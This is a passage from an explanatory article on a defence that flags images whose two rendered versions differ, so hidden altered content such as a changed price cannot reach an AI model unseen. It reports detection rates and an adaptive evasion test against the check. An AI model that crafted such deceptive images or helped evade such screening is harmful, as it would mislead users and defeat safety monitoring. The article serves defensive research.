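limited to values between 0 and 1. Here *σ*ₓ² and *σ*ᵧ² measure how much each version varies within the area, *σ*ₓᵧ measures how far they vary together, and *η* is a small constant that keeps the result stable in plain areas. If the two versions have the same pattern, *d* is close to 0. The check flags the file if *d* exceeds about 0.48 anywhere, so a changed price cannot hide in an otherwise identical picture.

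The check caught all 600 attacks in the main test and wrongly flagged 1 of 134 original phone photographs. With so few photographs, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Shen and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the check while showing different text in the two versions, and 1 of 100 succeeded. This result is promising, but it comes from the developers' own attack, and other researchers have not yet repeated it.

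If the screening system and the model receive the same pixels, an attacker has to fool both with a single image. Any adversarial perturbation is still present, because it is part of those pixels.
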